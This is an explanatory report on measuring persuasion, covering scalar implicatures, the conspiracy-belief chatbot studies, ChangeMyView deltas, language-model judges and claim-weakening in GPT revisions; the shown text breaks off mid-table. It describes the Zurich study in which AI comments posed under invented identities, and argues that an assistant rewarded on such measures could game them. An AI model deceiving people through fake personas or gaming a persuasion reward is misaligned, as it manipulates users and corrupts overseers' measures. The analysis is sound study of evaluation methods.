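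In logic, "some" means "at least one and possibly all", but someone who hears "John ate some cookies" will usually conclude that he didn't eat them all. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard explanation. The speaker could have used the more informative "all", so the listener assumes the speaker had a reason not to, probably that "all" would have been false. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature, because the words lie on a scale from weaker to stronger. People draw it more readily for some pairs of words than for others, so a result for "some" and "all" may not hold for "possible" and "certain".

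A sentence can be true even if its implicature is false. Huang and Snedeker (2009) illustrate this with the story of the Little Red Hen. A dog asks whether she has made the bread yet, and she replies that she has planted the grain. He can infer that she hasn't made it. If she had, her answer would be misleading but still true.

A speaker can therefore cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves, as in "Some remote teams lose productivity, in fact most of them do." Adding "in fact most of them do" to "No more than half of remote teams lose productivity" is a contradiction, because the literal meaning of "no more than half" rules out "most."

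An example in *Some inferences still take time* (Huang and Snedeker, 2018) is even closer to the assistant's conversation with the user. A reporter asks a movie star whether she addressed some of the rumors in her book. She replies that of course she addressed some of them, then continues with "in fact", using "some" in a way that is compatible with "all". She repeated the reporter's word because her answer was true, though incomplete. If she had stopped after the first sentence, a listener might well have thought that she had left some rumors out.

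Take again the user who says that most remote teams lose productivity and then agrees that some do. A scorer that treats the implicature as part of the answer can go wrong as follows:

1. The user accepted "some remote teams lose productivity".
2. Someone who believed that most do would have said "most".
3. The user therefore believes that no more than half do.
4. The user has given up the claim that most remote teams lose productivity.

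The mistake is in step 2, because the assistant, not the user, chose the word "some". The user could have added "in fact, most of them do" without taking anything back.

The same reasoning gives a very different result for the original question, "Would you agree that in some cases remote teams do just as well?" If the scorer adds "but not in most cases" to the user's yes, the resulting statement is consistent with the user's original claim. To record that the user abandoned that claim, the scorer has to read "some" as a much stronger word. A scorer can therefore make both errors, reading "some" as "only some" when the question weakens the user's own claim, and as something close to "most" when it weakens the opposing one. Both errors make the user appear to have moved toward the assistant.

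### When a language model does the scoring

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* summarises earlier work which found that language models give words such as "likely" roughly the same probabilities as people do, but that these probabilities shift with what the model already believes about the statement. Two models that disagree about remote work could therefore read the same "possible" differently, and the scorer's own opinion would affect its record of the user's opinion. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* also reports that models differ from people in the probabilities they attach to such phrases.

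Models have also done well on tests of the inference from "some" to "not all", but perhaps without making the inference. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), people and the model Gemma 3 27B recognised every scalar implicature they were given. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got every scalar item right even when the researchers withheld the sentence that was supposed to prompt the inference. They evidently defaulted to "not all" regardless of what anyone had said. A scorer with this default could attribute "not all" to a user who had done nothing to suggest it.

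On implicatures taken from natural conversation, which is closer to what a scorer would read, people were right 78% of the time. The best model was right 60% of the time, and every other model did worse than random guessing. A scorer could easily make two different errors in the same transcript, missing an implication the user intended and inferring one the user did not intend.

Some models may lean the other way. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking before answering makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" literally. The literal reading is correct when a user agrees to a question about "some", so thinking should reduce this error. But it could also make the scorer miss a real retreat. If a user who began with "most remote teams lose productivity" later says, unprompted, "well, some of them do", it is reasonable to infer "not most", because the user chose the weaker word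 themselves.

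## The conspiracy-belief chatbot studies: was only the evidence conceded?

Asking people to rate their belief as a number avoids much of the guesswork about hedges. If the remote-work user rates "Remote work makes teams less productive" at 90 out of 100 both before and after the conversation, nobody has to work out what they meant by agreeing to "some cases". Some of the best-known research on persuasive chatbots measures belief this way. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported that talking with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%.

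*Just the Facts*, a later paper by the same researchers, tested whether people had come to doubt the theory or had only conceded that their evidence for it was bad. It is the most direct test, in a persuasion experiment, of the problem this report covers. The chatbots were ordinary models instructed to persuade, and nobody trained them on the ratings. The experiments can therefore show whether a measure counts a concession as a change of belief, but not what an assistant would learn from being rewarded according to that measure.

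### Rating the same sentence twice

The procedure has six steps:

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they find credible and says why.
2. They describe what led them to it, such as particular evidence, events or personal experiences.
3. A language model condenses their account into a one-sentence assertion.
4. The participant rates their confidence that the sentence is true, from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). They also say whether it accurately summarises their view.
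5. They exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot, which has their written account, their rating and the sentence.
6. They rate the same sentence again.

The analysis included only people whose first rating was 50 or higher. In the 2024 study, a control group talked to the chatbot about something else, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Ratings fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second.

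Those figures needed correction. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan announced for *Science* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a code-merging error had put extra rows in the public dataset. The researchers said their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

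In September 2026 the researchers added corrected data to the study's public archive (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Data from*, 2024). The corrected data include 2,044 people in the primary analyses and still show a reduction of about 20%. A reanalysis in *Just the Facts* puts the two effects at about 17 and 13 points. These corrections don't affect the question of conceded evidence, because the errors concerned who was in the sample, not what the rated sentences contained.

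### How a rating can fall when the belief does not

Take an invented participant who believes that the local water company is hiding contamination, and who cites a leaked memo. The model writes, "The water company is hiding contamination, and the leaked memo is genuine." Call the theory T and the claim about the memo E. If the participant's credence in T is 0.8, and their credence in E given T is 0.9, their credence in the whole sentence is

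P(T and E) = P(T) × P(E given T) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The participant rates the sentence at 72. The chatbot then points out that the memo has the wrong letterhead, and the participant's credence in E given T drops to 0.5. Their credence in the whole sentence is now 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so the rating falls 32 points to 40, below the midpoint. They are still as sure as before that the company is hiding contamination. Krabbe's Peter similarly dropped the almanac but kept his thesis about the weather.

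Most people who cite a memo presumably count it as a reason to believe the theory, so doubting the memo should make them less confident in the theory. Suppose the participant is 80% sure that the memo is genuine, and would be 90% sure of the theory if the memo is genuine and 40% sure if it isn't. This again gives 0.80 for the theory and 0.72 for the whole sentence. If the chatbot halves their confidence in the memo and nothing else changes, their confidence in the theory falls to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.60.

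| | Credence in the theory | Credence in the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Afterward, if the theory rests on other reasons | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Afterward, if the memo was one of the reasons | 0.60 | 0.36 |

In the last row, the participant's credence in the theory falls by 20 points but their rating falls by 36, so the rating overstates how much their belief changed. Even if the chatbots did change people's minds, part of the measured effect could still come from participants conceding evidence.

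The main finding of *Just the Facts* doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Its Study 1 compared eight versions of the experiment, with 1,290 participants in all. Ratings fell by 10.9 points in the Baseline condition, which closely copied the 2024 treatment, and by only 3.8 when the chatbot was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning. The difference suggests that facts caused most of the drop, but it would also appear if people had conceded only their evidence, because a chatbot that offers no facts can't discredit a memo. The participants' explanations are just as ambiguous. Those whose ratings fell mostly credited the chatbot's facts and logic, as would someone who had learned only that the memo was a forgery.

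### Taking the evidence out of the sentence

The researchers therefore included a condition called Abstracted Summary, in which they instructed the model to leave the participant's specific evidence out of the sentence. If conceded evidence accounts for much of the Baseline effect, ratings should fall less when the sentence doesn't mention any.

They didn't. Ratings fell by 13.3 points among the 164 people in Abstracted Summary, compared with 10.9 among the 333 in Baseline. After adjustment for people's first ratings, the estimated difference was 2.25 points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.60 to 6.12. (Given the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range. Positive numbers mean a larger fall in Abstracted Summary.)

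The researchers also report a Bayes factor of 5.28 in favour of no difference. This is the probability density at a difference of exactly zero after taking the data into account, divided by the density there beforehand. The initial distribution was normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 20, which has a density of about 0.020 at zero. The updated distribution was roughly normal with mean 2.25 and standard deviation 1.97, and its density at zero was about 0.105. The ratio is about 5.3.

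The Bayes factor depends heavily on the standard deviation of 20 assumed for the difference between conditions. With a standard deviation of 10 it is about 2.6, and with 40 it is about 10. The whole Baseline effect was 10.9 points, so an assumption under which 20-point differences between conditions are unremarkable seems too broad. The fairer number is probably 2.6, which is weak evidence that the two conditions had exactly the same effect.

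The lower end of the interval, −1.60, matters more here than exact equality. It would mean that Abstracted Summary lost about 15% of the Baseline effect. The study wasn't designed to detect a loss that small. For this comparison, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least 6.0 points, which is more than half the Baseline effect. For most of its comparisons, the threshold was about 6 or 7 points. The interval includes only small losses because the estimate itself was positive.

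The 13.3-point drop within Abstracted Summary is informative even without the comparison. If those sentences really contained no evidence, conceding the evidence could not directly lower their ratings. The drop would have to reflect less confidence in the theory, apart from whatever drift occurs when people rate the same thing twice.

But the sentences may still have contained evidence. The standard prompt in Baseline already instructed the model not to "focus on the evidence provided for the belief". The Abstracted Summary prompt was more emphatic, but it made an exception for evidence "integral to the overarching conspiracy theory", so the two conditions differed less than you would expect from their names. According to *Just the Facts*, the rated statement often included participants' evidence despite the standard instruction, and the stricter one may sometimes have failed too. A model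 could reasonably treat the memo as integral to the water-company theory and mention it in both conditions. Comparing the conditions would then show nothing about conceded evidence for that participant.

The Abstracted Summary condition also changed the conversation slightly, because the chatbot's instructions used the rated sentence as the theory to argue against. In the water company example, that sentence was "the water company is hiding contamination", without the memo. The chatbot might therefore have attacked the theory more directly and lowered belief further, which could hide any reduction in the effect from leaving the evidence out of the rated sentence. This influence was probably small, because the chatbot still responded to the participant's full account and made about as many factual claims per conversation in Abstracted Summary (27.1) as in Baseline (26.2).

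A condition called Belief-First Rating provides some independent support. The researchers worried that writing about their evidence first might change people's initial ratings, so 137 people rated the sentence before being asked to elaborate. Their ratings fell by 10.3 points, close to the Baseline figure, and their initial ratings did not differ significantly from those in Baseline (82.5 against 80.5).

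This condition also helps test whether participants conceded only the evidence, because the model wrote the sentence without seeing the detailed account. The sentences averaged 22 words, compared with 32 under the standard procedure, so they had less room to mention a memo. They could still include some evidence, because the first question asked for reasons as well as a theory. Neither condition is a clean test, but the sentences in both should have contained less evidence, and the effect was about as large as before.

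### Checks that did not use the restated sentence

The first 2024 experiment also avoided the problem in another way. Participants rated 15 popular conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. The wording of these items was fixed in advance, so it couldn't include anyone's personal evidence. Of the participants, 303 had named a theory that closely resembled one of the 15. Costello and colleagues found that these people's ratings of the prewritten item fell by 12.0 points more with treatment than without.

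That is smaller than the 16.8 points for the restated sentences, though most of the effect remained. Conceded evidence could account for some of the gap, but so could the imperfect match between a standard item and what a person believes, or the 303 being only part of the sample.

Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered also fell, by about 3 points, while in the control group it rose by 1.6. In the second experiment, treated participants became more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory. Someone who had conceded only that a memo was forged would have no obvious reason to doubt other theories or avoid those accounts. These figures all predate the correction.

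The follow-ups help less with this question. Ten days and two months after the first experiment, belief in the theories had not changed significantly from its level just after the conversation. That counts against the idea that people backed down to end an argument and then returned to their old view. But a person who learns that a memo is forged will probably still think so two months later, so a narrow concession could last as long as a change of mind.

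Study 2 of *Just the Facts* added a control group, which Study 1 had lacked. Only people who give a high rating enter these experiments, and some of them will have rated the sentence higher than they usually would. Their second rating would tend to be lower even if nobody had argued with them, which is known as regression to the mean. This explains little of the effect, because ratings fell by only 1.4 points among the 203 people who chatted about an unrelated topic, compared with 14.6 among the 336 in the Baseline condition.

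The control group also helps show whether a change in wording affected the ratings. A note beside the first rating told participants that the question was about "the original theory itself", while the second question asked only whether "this statement" was true. Our water-company participant might follow the note and answer 80 for the theory, then 72 for the whole statement, without changing any belief. Control participants answered both versions and their ratings barely moved, so the wording had little effect on its own. It could matter more when combined with an argument about evidence. If the chatbot discredits the memo, the participant might go from 80 for the theory to 40 for the whole statement. The control group can't rule this out, because nobody in it heard such an argument.

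### Most people whose ratings fell still believed the theory

Even people whose ratings drop because of real doubt usually don't abandon the belief. In Study 1, the average Baseline rating fell from 80.5 to 69.6, which is still on the "true" side of the scale. Of the 315 Baseline participants who began above the midpoint, 52 (16.5%) ended below it. The figure was 19.0% in Abstracted Summary. In Study 2, 23.1% of Baseline participants crossed the midpoint, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

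A scorer that wrote "abandoned original position" whenever a rating fell would greatly overstate how many people had done so. In the seven Study 1 conditions that allowed the chatbot to use evidence, 1,058 people wrote a usable explanation of why they did or didn't find it persuasive, and 584 of them (55%) had lowered their rating. In the same conditions, only about 17% of those who started above the midpoint ended below it. The two groups don't fully overlap, but these figures suggest the scorer would be wrong about roughly two in three of the people it labelled.

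The midpoint is also a crude test. A participant who drops from 52 to 48 crosses it, while one who drops much further, from 100 to 55, does not. *Just the Facts* excludes people who started at exactly 50 from its main crossing figures, because they could cross by moving a single point. In Baseline, 10 of those 18 people ended below 50.

A lower rating also doesn't mean a person's beliefs have become more accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that chatbots could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

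### What a fixed sentence prevents, and what it leaves open

Asking the user to rate the original claim, in the same words, before and after the remote-work dialogue would have prevented the error. The scorer would have ignored the user's yes and credited the assistant only if the rating changed.

This protection depends on the sentence accurately stating what the participant believes. Suppose a participant thinks only that the water company was slow to publish a bad test result, but the model writes that the company is "hiding contamination". The participant might rate that sentence at 60, hear a good argument that nothing is hidden, and then rate it at 20. The record would show a large drop, although the participant still believes the company was slow to publish the result.

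A restatement that is too weak can instead hide a real change of belief. If a participant thinks the company is deliberately poisoning the town and the model writes only that it "has not been open about water quality", they may give a rating of 95 both before and after the conversation, even if the chatbot has convinced them that nobody was poisoning anyone.

The instructions to the restating model could make its restatement stronger or weaker than the participant's own statement. The model had to frame the belief as an assertion, which might remove a participant's "probably". It also had to write something the participant would "concur with", and the easiest way to do that is to make a weaker claim. GPT models have weakened claims in other settings when asked to revise them.

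The experiments did ask participants whether the summary was accurate. In the six Study 1 conditions that used the standard procedure, 5.6% said it wasn't, but the study didn't list this as a reason for exclusion. Study 2 excluded 88 people for saying the summary was inaccurate, about 9% of those who had passed the earlier checks. The first experiment in the 2024 study excluded 55 people for the same reason.

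A yes to this question is not conclusive, because the participant is again agreeing to a sentence that someone else wrote. The participant who suspects poisoning also thinks the company hasn't been open, so they might well accept the weaker sentence as a fair summary. "Is this accurate?" is a better question than "Do you agree?", but a participant in a hurry may treat them as the same. It would be safer to ask whether the sentence is stronger or weaker than what they meant.

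Using the same wording each time doesn't ensure that a participant understands it the same way, either. A participant could stretch the meaning of a word, as Freud did with "libido", and still rate "the water company is hiding contamination" at 80 after coming to think of "hiding" as mere slowness to publish. Their belief would have weakened a good deal without changing the rating.

The restating model in these experiments had no incentive to choose a sentence that would be easy to attack, because nobody rewarded it for lowering ratings. An assistant rewarded for lowering the rating of a sentence it wrote would have that incentive. In the water-company example, adding the doubtful memo to the sentence means the rating can fall by 32 points without any change in the participant's belief in the theory. Training on that reward could therefore favour restatements that include a person's weakest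 evidence, although no experiment described here has tested this.

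## Reddit's ChangeMyView: one mark for small and large changes of view

In the chatbot experiments, participants gave a number and the researchers decided what a fall in it meant. On ChangeMyView, a discussion forum on Reddit, the person who holds the view decides whether it has changed. They post an opinion with their reasons, and other users (the challengers) argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with the Greek letter delta (Δ), the mathematical symbol for change.

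For about ten years, researchers have used deltas as a record of successful persuasion. A delta is better evidence than the "yes" in the remote-work dialogue, because the poster volunteers it and has to explain it. But posters give the same mark for a complete reversal and for a small correction.

### What earns a delta

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) describes the forum's rules. Posters should accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view. They must give their reasons in at least 500 characters and then take part in the discussion. A delta must come with "an explanation as to why and how" the view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms each delta and keeps a leaderboard of how many each user has won. One of the forum's moderators wrote in a reader comment on Econlib (2015) that DeltaBot rejects deltas with very short explanations, and thought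 the minimum was 200 characters.

ChangeMyView asks users to award a delta for a change of view of any degree, and its guidance says the change need not be a reversal. The Next Web (2019) quotes the forum's instruction that any user, whether or not they wrote the original post, should give a delta to a comment that changed their view. A delta in a thread therefore does not necessarily show that the original poster's view changed, and Tan and colleagues count only the deltas that original posters gave.

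Real awards vary a great deal. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, reproduces a thread whose poster called "be yourself" totally useless advice. The poster's award comment says only that the reply changed their view. This reads like a reversal, but the poster could also have come to think the advice was slightly useful, since that too contradicts "totally useless".

In another thread, the poster argued that a well-paid job you dislike is better than a badly paid one you enjoy. The reply that earned a delta partly agreed. Its writer said they would probably be happier moving from a fun job at $25,000 to a dull one at $70,000, but that beyond a comfortable income, extra money matters less than liking the work. A poster persuaded by this still holds the original claim, but only about people who are short of money.

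Users can also award a delta for an argument that only shows an exception to their view. Malone (2017) interviewed Liz Weeks for NPR about her post on gifts, in which she judged a gift by what it does for the recipient and favoured cash. Thirty-five pages of argument about the purpose of gifts did not change her mind. Then someone told her to assume she was right about the purpose, and pointed out that cash doesn't always do the most for the recipient, because people don't always know the best thing to buy themselves. Weeks called this a very good point and awarded a delta, although it did not challenge her main principle about what gifts are for.

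Some posters say how limited their change of view is. In an award comment in The Next Web's article, the poster says that the reply addresses only a small part of their thinking. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) describes a poster who gave three deltas in one discussion, including one for the point that large and small businesses would be hard to define clearly.

If the remote-work user had posted their claim on the forum, they might have given a delta with any of these invented comments:

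- "I had this backwards. Remote teams get more done."
- "I now think it's only a problem for teams with a lot of new hires."
- "Fair point, I hadn't thought about support teams. They do fine."

DeltaBot would add one to the challenger's total in each case. Only the first comment clearly gives up the original claim.

The number of deltas per post also suggests that many deltas record something less than a reversal. Tan and colleagues found that posters who gave at least one delta in a discussion gave 1.5 on average. A poster can credit two replies for the same reversal, but once the poster has abandoned a view, later replies can't reverse it again. Several deltas in one discussion make more sense if each marks a change to part of the view.

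### From award to research label

*Winning Arguments* made the delta a standard research label. Tan and colleagues collected more than 20,000 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015, containing about 1.26 million posts and replies. They valued deltas because the participants themselves awarded them and each one identified a particular argument. In about 70% of discussions, the original poster awarded no deltas.

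Their main experiment paired each line of argument that won a delta with one from the same discussion that used similar words but didn't win one. They trained a classifier to pick the winner from the language alone. Using features that compared a reply's wording with the original post's, it picked correctly in 65.1% of new pairs, compared with 59.6% for a standard method based on which words the reply contained. Successful replies tended to use different content words from the post. These results cover all deltas, which include reversals and minor corrections in unknown proportions.

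Later researchers often describe the mark more simply. In *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022), a delta means that the poster "admits to have changed their view". *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), which tests an AI research system on the forum's data, uses the delta as its measure of success. Both descriptions are accurate if "changed" includes small changes, but someone who reads only the success rates could easily think that the posters abandoned their views.

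The delta rate depends on whether researchers count discussions, counterarguments or comments. Posters gave a delta in about 30% of the discussions Tan and colleagues studied. *Accelerating Social Science Research* reports that 10–15% of counterarguments typically earn one, while *The language of opinion change* counts 38,165 deltas among 3,690,687 comments, or about 1%. In the latter dataset, posters replied to another 504,550 comments without giving a delta, roughly 13 for every comment that earned one. Posters evidently don't give a delta every time they reply, but the rarity of deltas alone doesn't show how large the rewarded changes of view were.

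*Change My Frame* (Martínez Peguero and Watanabe, 2024) treats replies that won deltas as examples of reframing. Its dataset contains 32,306 pairs of a post and a direct reply that won a delta from the post's author. The paper defines a reframed sentence as one that shifts the emphasis but remains compatible with the original's core meaning, as when someone calls a half-empty glass half full. If every delta-winning reply fit this definition, a poster could accept all of them without giving up the original claim.

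That is very unlikely, since many people post to hear the other side. Martínez Peguero and Watanabe did not check each pair for compatibility, and the models they trained on the pairs did poorly, which they attributed to too much surrounding text. Still, nothing in the mark itself prevented them from reading it this way, or other researchers from counting the same kind of award as a changed mind.

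Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, distinguish three categories: full reversals, in which the poster explicitly abandons the original view; modifications, in which the poster revises or qualifies it; and concessions, in which the poster acknowledges good points without fully changing their mind. Their analysis uses only whether a reply won a delta, so they do not report how common each category is. They also warn that deltas probably understate small shifts. Posters may still award deltas for some small changes and not for others.

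### When the challenger concedes

Much of the research on concessions in the forum is about those the challenger makes, such as "you're right that money matters". These are easy to confuse with the poster's concessions, which a scorer might mistake for a change of mind.

Freeborn and colleagues studied 3,051 posts from Tan and colleagues' data. They used a language model to label each reply with any of ten strategies, then tested which strategies predicted a delta. "Conceding and compromising" was the strongest positive predictor (coefficient +0.86), followed by building empathy and rapport (+0.39). Challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) and changing the subject (−0.48) were negative predictors.

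Elena Musi and colleagues had reached a different result in 2018. They searched winning and losing comments for words that can introduce a concession, and had annotators judge whether each one did. These concessions were almost equally common in both. The two results don't strictly conflict, because a language model's judgment that a reply is conciliatory covers much more than particular connecting words, but they make it hard to say that conceding a point reliably wins deltas.

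Freeborn and colleagues think concessions work by bringing the two sides' background assumptions closer together, so that they respond to evidence more similarly. The conference version, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia's *Change My View*, includes a small model of this. Let C be the disputed claim and M a background assumption, such as "this person understands my situation". If M would make C more likely by an amount δ, then after both people have seen the evidence,

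difference in credence in C = δ × difference in credence in M

If δ is 0.5 and the two people's credences in M are 0.9 and 0.3, their credences in C differ by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If a concession had reduced the difference between their credences in M to 0.2, their credences in C would differ by only 0.1.

The thread about pay, which the conference paper uses as its illustration, also suggests a simpler explanation for the advantage of conceding. The successful challenger granted most of the poster's view and disputed the rest, so the poster had less to give up. Freeborn and colleagues' category includes offering compromises, which by definition means asking for only a partial change. Some of the advantage may therefore come from asking for less. Their data can't separate the two explanations, because a delta for a compromise counts the same as a delta for a reversal.

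### Language models as judges of the replies

If posters give deltas for such different changes, deltas are hard for a language model to predict. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) asked eight models to predict them. They took 2,262 posts from Tan and colleagues' collection, each with at least one direct reply that had won a delta. They paired each successful reply with a randomly chosen unsuccessful one to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs.

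Each model played the poster, read one reply at a time and decided whether to award a delta. Its instructions were to award one if the original claim "no longer fully represents what you believe", whether the change was "a total shift or a substantial adjustment". Chen and colleagues write that this does not require the poster to abandon the view completely.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

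κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Half of the replies had won deltas, so a model guessing at random would agree with the posters 50% of the time, however often it said yes. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with them on 58.9% of replies, for a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.178. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest kappa, 0.079, and agreed with them on about 54%. Kappas this low are usually called "slight" agreement.

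The models erred in opposite directions. The table shows the percentages for two of them, calculated from the error rates Chen and colleagues report. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite appears twice because the researchers also had every model judge the exchanges as an outside observer.

| Model and role | Delta-winning replies it rejected | Unsuccessful replies it accepted | All replies it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
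| GLM-4.7 as the poster | 62% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the poster | 16% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as an observer | 76% | 17% | 20% |

The posters had accepted 50% of the replies. Gemini could therefore report far too many changes of view when prompted to play the poster, and far too few when prompted to observe. All eight models accepted fewer replies as observers. A developer who used such a model to count changes of mind could get very different totals from the same arguments by rewording the prompt.

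Adding a second model as a check might not help much. The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with the posters, with kappas from 0.190 to 0.548 across pairs of models. If two models predict that a reply would change someone's view, they may be making the same mistake.

Not every disagreement between the model and a poster is a model error. A poster might give a delta for a minor exception, as the forum allows, while a model following the prompt could reasonably classify the exception as less than a "substantial adjustment". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the delta does not distinguish partial concessions from complete shifts. Some replies labelled unsuccessful may also have persuaded the poster after more discussion. Nobody gave the same task to human outsiders, who might also have found it hard.

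In the experiment, models had to predict a poster's reaction from only the original post and the challenger's reply, so it doesn't show how often a scorer mistakes a concession for a change of mind. The scorer in the remote-work dialogue, by contrast, had the user's answer and misread it. Chen and colleagues also left out deltas that posters gave only after some back-and-forth, where people tend to grant one point and contest the next. Their result is a reason not to let a model guess whether an argument worked, but they didn't test how well the same models would read a poster's own explanation.

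### The University of Zurich's covert experiment

The best-known use of deltas to judge AI is a study by researchers at the University of Zurich. Over about four months, ending in March 2025, they had language models post more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView without telling anyone on the forum. They compared three kinds of comment. Generic comments came from a model that saw only the post. For personalised comments, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, politics and other attributes from their posting history. The third kind came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

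In their circulated draft, the researchers reported that about 18% of the personalised comments had won deltas, compared with 17% of the generic comments and 9% of those from the fine-tuned model. They put these rates at three to six times the rate for human commenters. The fine-tuned model had the lowest rate, so imitating earlier winning comments didn't help here. This is little evidence of how a model rewarded for each delta would perform, since fine-tuning on old comments gives a model no feedback about whether its own comments work.

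The forum's moderators objected that nobody had agreed to take part and that the experiment broke the forum's rules on AI-generated comments. They were especially angry about the models' invented identities, which included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers replied that they had reviewed each comment before posting it, and that the dangers of AI persuasion justified a test under realistic conditions. The university's ethics committee warned the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

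The deception also makes the deltas harder to interpret. A poster who was persuaded by an assault survivor's account was responding to an invented story. They may have sincerely changed their view and then changed it back when the moderators revealed the experiment, but the delta count can't show that reversal.

The rate of deltas per comment also doesn't show how much posters changed their views. If, hypothetically, the AI comments mostly raised modest exceptions while human challengers mostly tried to overturn the whole claim, the AI comments could win several times as many deltas per comment without being better at persuading people to give up a view. The published rates don't show whether this happened. Posters explain their deltas in public, so a researcher could have sorted the deltas by the size of the change before comparing AI and human commenters.

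### The case for partial credit

The forum still has good reason to award deltas for smaller changes of view as well as reversals. If someone says that cash is always the best gift and then accepts that it sometimes isn't, they have dropped a false claim and kept whatever was right about it. A good argument should often have this result. If only reversals earned deltas, the challenger would get no credit for it, and posters might exaggerate how much their views had changed.

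A partial change of view can take stronger evidence than a reversal. In probability theory, the strength of evidence is the factor by which it multiplies the odds on a claim. A poster who drops from 95% to 80% sure still believes the claim, but their odds have fallen from 19:1 to 4:1, a factor of 4.75. A poster who drops from 55% to 45% has switched sides, but their odds have fallen by a factor of only about 1.5. If only the second change counted, the challenger with the much stronger argument would receive no mark.

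The leaderboard counts every delta equally, so a challenger who wants to climb it has a reason to look for easy ones, such as by disputing a careless "always" instead of the main claim. An assistant rewarded for getting the remote-work user to say yes would have the same incentive.

Tan and colleagues' results give only weak signs that people learn to collect easy deltas. They divided the attempts of frequent challengers (people who had tried to change at least 16 views) into four consecutive periods and found no rise in success from the first to the last. Such learning should have raised the success rate, unless challengers were also moving on to harder posts, which Tan and colleagues suggest is possible.

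Posters who resisted persuasion used more sweeping words, such as "ever", "nothing" and "anyone". A single exception refutes a sweeping claim, so this hints that looking for exceptions is not an easy way to win a delta. It is only a hint, because stubborn people may just write that way.

Hedging is another possible sign, because a challenger who writes "it could be the case that" asks the poster to accept a weaker claim. Tan and colleagues found more hedges in successful replies, but those replies were also longer, and the difference was not significant after the researchers cut both replies in each pair to the same length. Chen and colleagues found no significant link between hedges and posters' deltas in a regression that controlled for length.

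Kal Turnbull, who created the forum, later launched a separate site. According to Engadget (2019), its users could mark a comment as illuminating as well as award a delta. Someone who learned something from a reply but kept their view could credit the reply without claiming to have changed their mind.

The forum's rule that users must explain each delta also protects against the error in the remote-work dialogue. A user who already knew that some remote teams do well would have had to write a couple of sentences about how hearing it had changed their view, and many such users would have had nothing to write.

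## GPT models that weaken the claims they are asked to revise

On ChangeMyView, posters explain a delta in their own words, but a scorer may never see the user's words. If conversations are long, a developer might have one language model summarise what the user said and another compare the summary with the user's opening claim. Suppose the remote-work user finishes by saying, "I still think remote work makes teams less productive," and the summary reads, "The user thinks remote work may make teams less productive." The second model will wrongly record that the user has softened the claim, because the first model added "may".

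The most detailed evidence that models weaken claims in this way comes from scientific writing. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise paragraphs from research papers and tracked what happened to each claim. They did not test summaries of conversations, so applying their results to users' beliefs is an inference.

### The revision task

Liao and colleagues took 77 paragraphs from 20 peer-reviewed computer science papers that first appeared online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so no such chatbot had helped to write them. Twelve models revised the paragraphs: eight versions of OpenAI's GPT, from GPT-4o to GPT-6-astra, plus Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. Each model saw one paragraph at a time, with a note on where in the paper it came from. The researchers told the model that the paper was going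 to a leading conference and asked it to revise the paragraph "so that it holds up under peer review".

In one original, the researchers write that their results imply their method, ACML, "is a general model". In GPT-6-astra's revision, the findings "do not establish general applicability". The researchers had no part in the revision and had not changed their minds, but anyone who read only the new version would think they doubted the claim.

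### Six labels for what happens to a claim

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tracked the claims in two steps. It first listed the claims in each original paragraph at their original strength, leaving out plain descriptions of procedure. The lists contained 482 claims in total. It then read the original, the list and one revision, and gave each claim one of six labels, without being told which model had written the revision.

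The table gives the labels, with invented summaries of the remote-work user's claim, "Remote work makes teams less productive."

| Label | What the new text does | Summary of the remote-work user |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | States the claim at about the same strength | "The user thinks remote work makes teams less productive." |
| Strengthened | States it more strongly, broadly or definitely | "The user thinks remote work makes every team less productive." |
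| Weakened | Still asserts it, but tentatively or partially | "The user thinks remote work may make teams less productive." |
| Scoped | Still asserts it, but only for particular settings | "The user thinks remote work makes teams at their company less productive." |
| Retracted | Says it is false, not shown, or true only in a narrower form | "The user does not claim that remote work makes teams in general less productive." |
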